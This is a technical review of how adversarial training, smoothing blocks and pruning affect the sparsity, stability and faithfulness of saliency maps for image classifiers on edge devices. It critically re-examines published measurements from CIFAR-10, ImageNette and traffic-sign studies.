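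Uploading the large network's update took 0.9 seconds instead of 48.2. The accuracy experiments used the medium network and ran for 50 rounds of five epochs each, which would take an Orin about 56 hours at 800 seconds per epoch. Even the smallest transformer needs ten times the 60 megabytes that FedProphet allows for its weakest devices, so Lorica suits vehicles and powerful boards better than cheap cameras.

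The accuracies come from 15 devices simulated on four A100 server GPUs. With the medium network on CIFAR-10, Lorica reached 60.8 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and 57.5 per cent under the PGD attack. The advertised robustness gain of up to 35.3 per cent is relative to a baseline that scored 42.5 per cent under attack, so the gain is 15 percentage points. That baseline scored lower on clean pictures, at 39.3 per cent. A thorough attack should never raise accuracy, because it can always leave the picture unchanged, so the robustness figures need an independent check with a stronger attack.

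Using fewer attack steps would reduce both training time and memory swapping. *SAFE* (2026), a federated method for brain-computer interfaces, uses one-step FGSM because its devices have little computing power. FADE and FedProphet use ten steps in their published experiments. They could probably use one-step FGSM too, at the risk of catastrophic overfitting.

Other recent savings apply to ordinary federated learning. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) stores the optimiser's values in fewer bits, which reduces the memory held between training steps by a factor of 3.37. *DART* (2025) reports energy use for robust federated learning, but it measures robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur, not to adversarial attacks. The literature of 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no energy measurements for federated adversarial training.

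### Explanations of a jointly trained network

There also appears to be no published test of explanations for a network that devices trained jointly to resist adversarial examples. In the closest work, *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) trained a detector for faked face videos across five simulated organisations, without adversarial training, and compared its Grad-CAM maps with those of a centrally trained detector. They measured the maps' faithfulness with a deletion test based on the network's confidence.

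The federated maps were at least as faithful as the central ones when the organisations held similar or moderately different data, but they became scattered and, on average, misleading when the data differed extremely. The loss of faithfulness grew at each of the four levels of difference, although four values would fall in that order by chance one time in 24.

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) examines attribution poisoning, in which an attacker targets the explanations themselves. Neither study shows what happens to a heat map when devices also train against PGD. The question is relevant to FedProphet because its devices held very uneven data, with most of each device's CIFAR-10 pictures coming from two classes.

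## Saliency maps from adversarially trained image classifiers

The saliency map of an ordinary network often looks like scattered noise, while that of an adversarially trained network tends to show the object's outline. This side effect is useful on edge devices because the extra computation happens during training, and the device computes the same plain gradient as before. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the clearer maps, but these hold exactly only in very simple networks and loosely in deep ones.

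### Why the map resembles the picture

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value in the picture $x$ by a weight from a list $z$, adds up the products and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. The gradient of this score is $z$, so $z$ is also the saliency map. The classifier's robustness at $x$ is the distance to the nearest picture that gets a different answer:

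$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}$$

The same expression measures how closely the map matches the direction of the picture, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. Suppose a picture has two pixels, with values 3 and 4. If the weights are 1 and 0, an attacker has to move the picture by 3 to change the answer. If the weights are 3 and 4, the map is identical to the picture and the distance is 5, the largest possible. A more robust linear classifier therefore has a map that looks more like the picture.

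Adding a constant to the score breaks the equality, and deep networks have such constants in most layers. They are also nonlinear, so the gradient may change between the image and the decision boundary. To test how well the relationship still holds, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven different settings. They made the networks robust by penalising large gradients, not by training on adversarial images. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off.

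Within a single ImageNet network, however, they saw no correlation between the two quantities across pictures. An operator at the gate therefore cannot infer from a clear map that the picture would be hard to attack. A map's resemblance to the picture is also a doubtful sign of quality, because a simple edge detector produces maps that look like the picture without using the network.

### Why the map is sparser

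Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain sparsity in a one-layer network. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the loss has the form $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $g$ never decreases. The worst allowed attack moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction counts against the correct label, which turns the loss into

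$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

The first term penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, on average, a training step shrinks the weights of a group of inputs if their link to the label is weaker than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight of an input with a link of strength 0.03 moves towards zero, while that of an input with a link of strength 0.4 can grow. In a one-layer network, an input's Integrated Gradients score is proportional to its weight, so the attributions also become sparse.

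The argument does not extend to deep networks, which have no single weight per pixel. Chalasani and colleagues tested whether sparse weights could still explain the sparse attributions by comparing adversarial training with an ordinary penalty on weight size. For two logistic regression models, the two methods made the attributions about equally sparse. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 per cent, whereas the weight penalty raised the index by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 per cent. Something other than sparse weights must therefore produce most of the effect in deep networks.

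Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, offer a better candidate. If the budget is small, the loss around the picture is nearly a straight slope. The attacker gains most by moving each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in its uphill direction, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

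Suppose the loss has slopes of 3 and $-0.2$ with respect to two pixels, and an attack can change each pixel by up to 0.1. The attack then raises the loss by $0.1 \times (3 + 0.2) = 0.32$. Training against it puts the same pressure on every slope, however small, which tends to push the weak ones to zero and leave a few strong ones. Apart from a factor that depends on the network's confidence, this training penalizes the saliency map directly, and it does so in networks of any depth.

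The approximation error grows with the square of the perturbation budget, so it is about ten times as large at 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, as at the usual 8/255. Gong and colleagues also point out an advantage of adversarial training over cleaning up a noisy map afterwards. In one of their examples, deleting the weak pixels from a finished map lowered its fidelity score by more than 82 per cent. Adversarial training changes the network instead, so the map remains the network's true gradient.

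### Gradients and the decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) offer a third account in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. They argue that an explanation should describe the boundary that separates the predicted class from the others. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to this boundary and shows which combination of pixels decides the answer.

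A network with ReLU activations divides the space of pictures into many small regions and is linear within each. If the nearest piece of the boundary lies in the same region as the picture, the gradient is still perpendicular to it. If it lies in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular to a boundary that does not exist there. Wang and colleagues show how far the gradient can then be off. If the map changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, $n$ is the gradient at the nearest boundary point $x'$, and $x'$ lies within the neighbourhood where this limit holds, then

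$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a boundary at distance 2, the error is at most 1. But adversarial training is meant to move the boundary farther from the input. If the distance doubles to 4, $\lambda$ has to fall below 0.25 for the bound to drop below 1. So the formula alone cannot show that robust networks have better maps.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference in ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, using several attacks to find a nearby boundary point. The average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for the ordinary network, 2.25 after adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, and 1.61 with 8/255. Part of this fall may only reflect shorter gradients, since adversarial training penalises gradient length and the distance depends on length as well as direction.

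Adversarial training also increased the share of attribution that fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. For the vanilla gradient, the share rose from 0.47 in an ordinary network to 0.60 in one trained against perturbations with bounded Euclidean norm. For Integrated Gradients, it rose from 0.50 to 0.65. On the ordinary network, SmoothGrad reached 0.55, and a new method that starts Integrated Gradients from the nearest point on the decision boundary reached 0.54.

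These figures are encouraging for edge devices. SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a vanilla gradient, and the boundary method has to run several attacks for each picture. On this measure, the vanilla gradient of a robust network beat both of these methods on an ordinary one. The advantage did not extend to a second measure, the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores, which stayed at 0.33 for the vanilla gradient. The theory also does not cover Grad-CAM, LIME and other methods that do not use the gradient with respect to the pixels. A network may well rely on the background, in which case a faithful map should extend beyond the box.

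### How curvature limits stability

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, turn to stability. They begin with a one-layer network $f(x) = H(\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. Its vanilla gradient is $H'(s)\,w$ with $s = \langle w,x\rangle$. If a disturbance changes the picture to $x'$ and the sum to $s'$, the map changes by

$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)|\;\|w\|$$

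The slope $H'$ cannot change faster than its own derivative $H''$ allows, so the first factor is at most $\sup|H''|\,|s'-s|$. The sum, in turn, can change by at most $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Together these steps give

$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

For the sigmoid activation, the largest value of $|H''|$ is about 0.096. If the image changes by 0.1 and the weights have norm 5, the map can change by at most $0.096 \times 25 \times 0.1 = 0.24$. With a weight norm of 2, the limit is 0.038, about a sixth as large. But smaller weights also shrink the map, and its maximum length falls from 1.25 to 0.5. As a share of that length, the limit falls from 19 to 8 per cent, a factor of 2.5.

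The bound is useful only for very small disturbances. In the gate camera's 19,200-value picture, shifting every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 4.3. For a weight norm of 5, the bound is then above 10, although the map can never be longer than 1.25. The bound also requires a smooth activation. ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, where the slope jumps, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for most image classifiers and serves only as an analogy.

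Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar bound for Integrated Gradients, with an extra term that grows with the distance between the picture and the baseline. For a mid-grey gate picture and a black baseline, that distance is about 69 and the extra term makes up nearly the whole bound, although they call the dependence on distance benign.

The bound covers only input-side stability. Output-side stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the output, and in the same one-layer network this ratio is, for small disturbances, proportional to

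$$\frac{|H''(s)|}{H'(s)^2}$$

The ratio does not depend on the weight norm. If the sigmoid's output is 0.9, the ratio is about 8.9 whether the norm is 5 or 2. Even in the simplest case, shrinking the weights can therefore make a map steadier against input noise without making it steadier relative to the output.

### Three ways to train the same network

Bhusal and colleagues trained each network in three ways: normally, against PGD, and against PGD with an added smoothing block. They used a small network with two convolutional layers for Fashion-MNIST (grayscale images of clothing), WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 for ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They kept the other training settings the same so that differences between the maps would come from the training method.

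The smoothing block sits after the first convolutional or residual block. It takes that block's feature maps $A$ and computes

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ replaces each value with a weighted average of the 3 by 3 square around it. The 1 by 1 convolution then mixes the smoothed feature maps with learned weights, and the block adds the result to the unsmoothed maps.

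Suppose there is one feature map, the filter takes a plain average and the learned weight is 1. A broad area of 9s becomes 18, while a single 9 surrounded by zeros has a smoothed value of 1 and becomes only 10. Isolated spikes therefore shrink relative to broad patterns and have less influence on later layers. But the network can also learn a weight of $-1$, which removes the broad area and leaves the spike at 8. Because the block doesn't force the network to smooth, measurements are needed to show whether it does.

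The table shows the results for the vanilla gradient. Each cell gives the value after normal training, after adversarial training, and after adversarial training with smoothing.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
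| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Output-side instability (lower is better) | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| ROAD score (higher is more faithful) | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |

The explanation scores are averages over 1,000 test images that all three versions of the network classified correctly. The clearest result is the increase in sparsity on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which agrees with the theory and with earlier measurements by Chalasani and colleagues. Integrated Gradients maps also became sparser on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, their sparsity increased less than that of the vanilla gradient maps, probably because they were sparser to begin with.

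Bhusal and colleagues also tested how stable the maps were when the input changed. They added random noise that left the prediction unchanged and compared the maps by structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Adversarial training made the maps more similar on every dataset, and smoothing increased the similarity further, most clearly on ImageNette.

Output-side instability rose in every case, by 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 19 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between sparse maps and stable ones. Part of the increase may come from the measure, which divides the change in each pixel's score by the original score. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a change of 100 per cent, while a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 counts as 10 per cent. Sparse maps contain many scores close to zero, so tiny changes can make them look unstable. The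 measure's bias against networks with steady outputs may also contribute.

Smoothing reversed about two thirds of the increase on Fashion-MNIST and about four fifths on ImageNette, but only a twentieth on CIFAR-10. The position of the smoothing block made little difference to sparsity, but on CIFAR-10, placing it after the second or third residual block left the maps slightly less stable than adversarial training alone.

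### Faithfulness

The ROAD score in the table is the average drop in the network's output as the test removes the highest-ranked pixels. Adversarial training changed the score little for the vanilla gradient, but raised it for Integrated Gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. On Fashion-MNIST, the Integrated Gradients score fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31, and smoothing lowered it further to 0.28. Bhusal and colleagues' claim that smoothing preserves faithfulness holds for most of the comparisons but not for this one.

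Comparing ROAD scores between networks is risky because removing pixels lowers the output of some networks more than others. Suppose removing random pixels lowers the output by 0.10 in one network and 0.17 in another. A map that scores 0.20 on the first network would then beat a random ranking by 0.10, while a map that scores 0.23 on the second would beat it by only 0.06. Bhusal and colleagues do not report such a random baseline, so the modest gains could come from differences between the networks rather than from better maps.

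### How reliable the small differences are

Many of the differences are tiny. On CIFAR-10, for example, smoothing lowered output-side instability from 2.55 to 2.54. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights usually gives slightly different results, and Bhusal and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Their comparison of two nearly identical filters gives an idea of how large this spread might be. They repeated the experiments with a mean filter, which weights all nine values in the 3 by 3 window equally, in place of the Gaussian one. A Gaussian filter normally gives the centre more weight, but here its width grows with the size of the picture. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives a standard deviation of 5.15 pixels, far wider than the window, so the Gaussian weights range only from 0.110 to 0.114, compared with 0.111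 for the mean filter. The two filters are even closer on the larger ImageNette pictures.

The Gaussian and mean filters are nearly identical, but their results differ considerably. For the vanilla gradient on ImageNette, output-side instability was 2.88 without smoothing, 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the mean filter. The gap between the filters is about twice as large as the improvement credited to Gaussian smoothing. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian filter lowered instability from 9.19 to 8.56, and the mean filter raised it to 10.18. Unless the two versions differ in some other way, chance in training seems to affect instability as much as the smoothing block does. Chance probably doesn't explain the large gains in sparsity.

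The attack settings raise further doubts. Bhusal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with an attack budget of 0.1, or 25.5 brightness levels, about three times the usual 8. A larger budget should make the task much harder, yet their robust accuracy of 54.3 per cent is higher than the 45.8 per cent that Mądry and colleagues reached with a similar network at 8 levels. Bhusal and colleagues give attack settings only for training, so the test attack may have used a smaller budget.

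On ImageNette, adversarial training used a perturbation budget of only one brightness level, yet the network's clean accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. Its robust accuracy was 12.2 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. The step size was twice the budget, so every attack step pushed each pixel value to the edge of the allowed range and PGD never tested intermediate values. The saliency maps became more stable even though the network was hardly robust. Its weak robustness may explain why the Gini index rose by only 0.02.

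### What people preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also showed vanilla gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw 20 pictures, ten from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, with a map from each of the three networks. The students did not know which network had produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible one.

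| | Normal training | Adversarial training | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training raised trust by one point, while smoothing raised it by only 0.06, which was statistically significant but negligible in practice. The preference for smoothing was much stronger when the maps appeared side by side. Students described the ordinary maps as too noisy and those from adversarial training as sharper but missing parts of the object's structure.

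These ratings measure whether people approve of a map, not whether it shows what the network relied on. Suppose the gate network recognises forklifts by the yellow lines on the floor where they usually drive. Most people would rate a faithful map poorly because it would highlight the floor. They would find a map that traced the forklift convincing, and would not see the fault. The students could not check which pixels the network relied on, so the study cannot show that their trust was justified. A more useful test for the gate would be whether operators with a map spot more false alarms than operators without one.

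### What smoothing costs on the device

Unlike the attack steps, the smoothing block stays in the finished network. Bhusal and colleagues give no running times, so the cost has to come from counting multiplications. For $K$ feature maps of $H$ by $W$ values, the block needs about

$$HW\,(9K + K^2)$$

In WideResNet-28-10, the first residual block outputs 160 feature maps of 32 by 32. At that size, the smoothing block takes about 28 million multiplications, roughly 0.5% of the network's 5.2 billion. Its 25,600 learned weights are an even smaller share of the network's weights.

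The block's share of the computation is larger in a small network. If each of the gate camera's ten layers outputs 12 feature maps of 40 by 40 and uses 3 by 3 filters, the network needs about 21 million multiplications and the block adds about 0.4 million, or 2 per cent. If the classifier takes 50 milliseconds per picture, the block adds about one millisecond. Memory might be a bigger problem, because the block has to keep the original feature maps until it adds the smoothed ones. A simple implementation would need a third buffer of 19 kilobytes, in addition to the 38 kilobytes that inference already uses. Careful programming could avoid this buffer by adding the results in place.

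The tested networks are too large for microcontrollers. Even the small Fashion-MNIST network has a 1,024-unit layer with about 3.2 million weights. In 8-bit form, these weights take 3.2 megabytes, while a typical microcontroller has about one megabyte of storage. The CIFAR-10 network, with about 36 million weights, would fit on a phone or a Jetson board. It is hard to predict from these results how the saliency maps of a much smaller adversarially trained network would look, because such a network may lack the capacity to become robust.

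### Cheaper ways to get cleaner maps

With forty attack steps, each training step takes about 28 times as much compute as an ordinary one. If a WideResNet-28-10 trained at the speed that Gupta and colleagues measured, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would take roughly 60 hours on two V100 GPUs. Training for sparser maps alone may take far less compute. Chalasani and colleagues used a perturbation budget of one brightness level and only two attack steps on CIFAR-10, which takes about 2.3 times the compute of ordinary training. Their gain of 0.081 in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients is close to the 0.10 that Bhusal and colleagues obtained with a budget 25 times as large. However, a network trained this way would offer little protection against attacks with the usual budget of 8 brightness levels, so a manufacturer that wants both sparser maps and robustness still needs the extra compute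 that robustness requires.

One-step training should also make the maps sparser, because FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation when the loss is linear, which is what Gong and colleagues' argument assumes. This effect would end with catastrophic overfitting. In the collapsed network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured, gradients at two nearby points had almost unrelated directions, so slight noise would probably change its saliency maps almost completely. Checking the maps on a few noisy images during training might therefore give an additional warning of catastrophic overfitting.

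Robust distillation might carry the effect over to a smaller network, because it also penalizes the student for changing its output under attack. This is only a theoretical prediction. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities but isn't trained on its saliency maps, so the two networks could rely on different pixels.

Saliency-guided training, which Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues proposed in 2021, aims at better maps directly and needs no attacker. For each training picture, it computes the gradient and replaces the pixels with the smallest values by random ones. The network then has to classify the original picture correctly and give nearly the same probabilities for the altered picture $\tilde{x}$:

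$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

The method trains the network to ignore pixels that its own saliency map ranks low, such as those showing the warehouse floor in a picture of a forklift. A training step takes about 8 of the units used earlier (2 for the gradient and 3 for each of the two pictures), compared with 23 for ten-step PGD. The finished network contains no extra block. But the altered pixels are random and not chosen to fool the network, so there is no reason to expect much resistance to PGD.

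For a gate camera that only needs readable maps, saliency-guided training or adversarial training with a very small attack budget seems the better choice. If the camera also has to withstand attacks, full adversarial training is the natural choice, and it makes the maps sparser without any extra work. The manufacturer should still test the explanations on its own pictures, because results on traffic signs show that adversarial training does not always improve them.

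## Traffic-sign recognition: explanations after adversarial training and after pruning

Makers of cars, drones and roadside cameras often prune their networks to fit them on small hardware. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked whether pruning could also improve explanations, without the heavy computation of adversarial training. They conclude that it can and advise practitioners to prefer pruning, but their measurements do not adequately support that advice.

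Suwal and colleagues reason that adversarial training shortens the gradient, which should make saliency maps less noisy, and they expect pruning to do the same because it makes the network simpler. They state this as an inequality but report no measurements of it. Even if pruning does shorten the gradient, it can improve the Gini index or the ROAD result only if it also changes the scores in a map relative to one another. Halving every score leaves the Gini index unchanged because the index divides each score by the total, and it leaves the ROAD result unchanged because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels.

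### The networks and the pruning

Suwal and colleagues used two traffic-sign datasets, LISA and GTSRB. LISA has 7,855 labelled examples of 47 types of US sign, filmed from a car, in sizes from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels. GTSRB has more than 50,000 pictures of 43 types of German sign. They trained a VGG-16 on each dataset for 100 epochs and also trained a ResNet-18 on LISA. For adversarial training they used forty PGD steps with a budget of 0.01, which is about 2.6 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also trained on LISA with a budget of 0.1, or 25.5 levels.

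They pruned in three ways:

- Layer-wise weight pruning removed the smallest 20 per cent of the weights in each convolutional layer and 10 per cent in the output layers, or 19 per cent overall.
- Global weight pruning removed the smallest 20 per cent of all weights, wherever they were in the network.
- Filter pruning removed 10 per cent of the filters or neurons in every layer except the last. Suwal and colleagues chose a lower share here because accuracy suffered more.

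They applied each kind of pruning before training, after training, and after training with another 50 epochs of fine-tuning. Pruning before training has little information to use, since the weights are still random. By epoch count, training and fine-tuning a network on the server takes about 1.5 times the computation of ordinary training, compared with nearly 28 times for adversarial training with forty steps.

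### Clean accuracy

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent. For the pruned networks it shows the range over the three kinds of pruning.

| | LISA, VGG-16 | GTSRB, VGG-16 | LISA, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 99.2 or 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Adversarial training | 97.5 | 98.6 or 99.2 | 84.2 |
| Pruned before training | 91.3–94.5 | 94.4–99.5 | 95.1–97.1 |
| Pruned after training | 93.8–94.8 | 96.9–99.9 | 89.1–97.9 |
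| Pruned after training, fine-tuned | 94.9–95.4 | 98.1–99.9 | 96.8–99.4 |

One stated reason for avoiding adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on unchanged pictures. It lowered VGG-16's accuracy on LISA by only 0.1 percentage points, while pruning lowered it by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 14 points, which fits the argument better. With the larger budget of 0.1, VGG-16's accuracy fell from about 97 to 93 per cent.

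Suwal and colleagues give two accuracies for each unpruned GTSRB network, depending on which pruned networks they compare it with, and don't explain the difference of 0.6 to 0.7 points. A VGG-16 that starts training with 10 per cent fewer filters loses 6.3 points, which is surprising because a slightly narrower network normally learns almost as well. The training run may have gone badly.

### Sparsity

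Suwal and colleagues report the Gini index only as a difference from the ordinary network, so a positive number means a sparser map. The table shows the results for VGG-16.

| | Vanilla gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, adversarial, budget 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| LISA, adversarial, budget 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| LISA, weights pruned before training | −0.05 to −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.05 |
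| LISA, filters pruned before training | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| LISA, pruned after training | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| GTSRB, adversarial, budget 0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| GTSRB, pruned after training | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |

(The published table for the budget of 0.1 names the ResNet, but its values for the pruned networks match those of the VGG-16, so the label is probably a slip.)

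Pruning after training left the sparsity of the maps practically unchanged. Pruning before training made the LISA maps less sparse, and filter pruning made them much less sparse. Yet Suwal and colleagues describe the maps of all the networks pruned before training as much sparser than those from adversarial training. They argue that the Gini index does not capture a real improvement, because the pruned networks concentrate on the outlines that matter, such as the figure on a pedestrian sign.

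That is possible in principle, because the index ignores where the scores are. Shuffling a map's pixels at random doesn't change it, even if a clear outline turns into scattered dots. But this explains the unchanged values better than the drop of 0.21, because a drop means that the scores spread out. The visual judgement also rests on a few example pictures that the researchers assessed themselves. A blind comparison, like the one Bhusal and colleagues ran with students, would have been stronger evidence, as would a measurement of how much of each map falls on the sign's symbol.

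### Why adversarial training had mixed effects

Adversarial training made the maps slightly sparser on GTSRB and slightly less sparse on LISA, with the same network and budget. Suwal and colleagues attribute the weak result to the images' low resolution, noting that others found sparser maps on larger images. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) also found an advantage on larger images when they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five networks on ImageNet photographs. The gradient maps of the robust versions located the main object significantly better, but class activation maps showed no significant difference.

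Resolution could plausibly matter, because the penalty that Gong and colleagues derived adds up the slopes of all the pixels, and a 224 by 224 picture has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 one. But low resolution can't be the whole reason. In the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the vanilla gradient by about 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST (28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (32 by 32), but by only 0.02 on the much larger ImageNette pictures.

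The budget could also explain the difference, since it was one brightness level on ImageNette and 25.5 on CIFAR-10. On LISA, too, the larger budget raised the index by 0.02 to 0.03, as expected, but the index still ended below that of the ordinary network. Chalasani and colleagues obtained a clear gain on CIFAR-10 with a budget of a single level, so a small budget doesn't by itself make maps less sparse.

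The design of the signs probably matters as well. They have a few flat colours and bold shapes, so an ordinary network may already rely on features that a small attack can't change. This would be consistent with the VGG-16 losing almost no accuracy in adversarial training on LISA. The absolute Gini values would also help, because a map that is already sparse has less room to become sparser. Chance is a weaker explanation for LISA, where the ResNet-18's maps also became less sparse under all three explanation methods, by 0.01 to 0.06. Training the same network on the same signs at several resolutions and budgets, with a few repetitions of each, would settle most of these questions.

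### The ROAD curves

The main evidence for pruning comes from ROAD, for which Suwal and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They took a steeper fall in accuracy to mean that the saliency map was more faithful.

With the vanilla gradient on LISA, every pruned VGG-16 except the one with filters pruned before training lost accuracy faster than the ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The difference was clearest over the first 40 per cent of pixels. With Integrated Gradients, the network with global pruning and fine-tuning had the steepest curve. With SmoothGrad, the three networks pruned before training had the steepest curves. The larger attack budget of 0.1 made the adversarially trained network's curves steeper, but those of the pruned networks remained steeper still.

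On GTSRB, the larger of the two datasets, the pruned networks' curves overlapped with the ordinary network's, so pruning brought no visible gain in faithfulness. Only the adversarially trained network did worse. With the ResNet-18 on LISA, however, the adversarially trained network had the steepest vanilla-gradient curve until half the pixels were removed, while the ordinary network's curve was almost flat.

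### Comparing curves between networks

All of these comparisons are between different networks, so their results, like the ROAD scores of Bhusal and colleagues, depend on the network as well as on the map. Rong and colleagues designed and validated ROAD for ranking explanation methods on the same network. A pruned network may lose accuracy quickly whichever pixels are removed. Adversarial training makes a network's predictions less sensitive to shifts in pixel values, so its accuracy curve may stay high even if its map is excellent.

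Here are invented accuracies for two such networks, in per cent, when the pixels go in the map's order and in random order.

| Pixels removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned network, map's order | 95 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Pruned network, random order | 95 | 75 | 57 | 48 |
| Robust network, map's order | 95 | 88 | 78 | 66 |
| Robust network, random order | 95 | 94 | 92 | 89 |

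The pruned network's curve is much steeper, but removing pixels according to its map lowers accuracy by only 6.7 points more than removing them at random, averaged over the three steps. For the robust network the difference is 14.3 points, so its map identifies the important pixels better. Suwal and colleagues don't show curves for random removal, so we can't tell whether their networks behave like these.

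Some independent evidence suggests that pruned networks are fragile. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that pruned ImageNet networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on corrupted pictures, particularly noisy ones. The problem grew with the share of weights removed, so it may be small at 20 per cent. The traffic-sign results are mixed. Among the ResNet-18 networks, the least accurate one, which was adversarially trained and had 84.2 per cent accuracy, had the steep vanilla-gradient curve. But the least accurate VGG-16 on LISA, whose filters were pruned before training, had a steep curve for SmoothGrad and not for the vanilla gradient. Fragility alone would have made both curves steep, so the quality of the maps must matter too.

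Even two equally sturdy networks with perfect explanations can get different scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two small models that each have four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Both outputs are 1, and the true importance of each input is its coefficient. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a common summary of removal tests. $f_2$ scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs, although both explanations are correct.

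Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could produce for the model and input, and computing

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both models then score 1. In tests on twelve language models, the highest possible score on the same short reviews was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Normalising hardly changed the ranking of explanation methods within a model, where the rank correlation between before and after was at least 0.81, but for rankings of models the correlation fell as low as 0.25. The tests used text, but the four-input example applies just as well to pixels.

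The bias can also favour robust networks. Nourelahi and colleagues used Deletion, a removal test that measures the network's confidence in the right class and counts a smaller area under the curve as better. Deletion favoured the robust networks, while Insertion, which starts from a blank picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, favoured the ordinary ones. The results differed because the robust networks were less confident. The robust ResNet-50 gave the right class an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary one, and a Deletion curve that starts lower has less area under it. Suwal and colleagues plotted accuracy instead, which avoids this particular problem.

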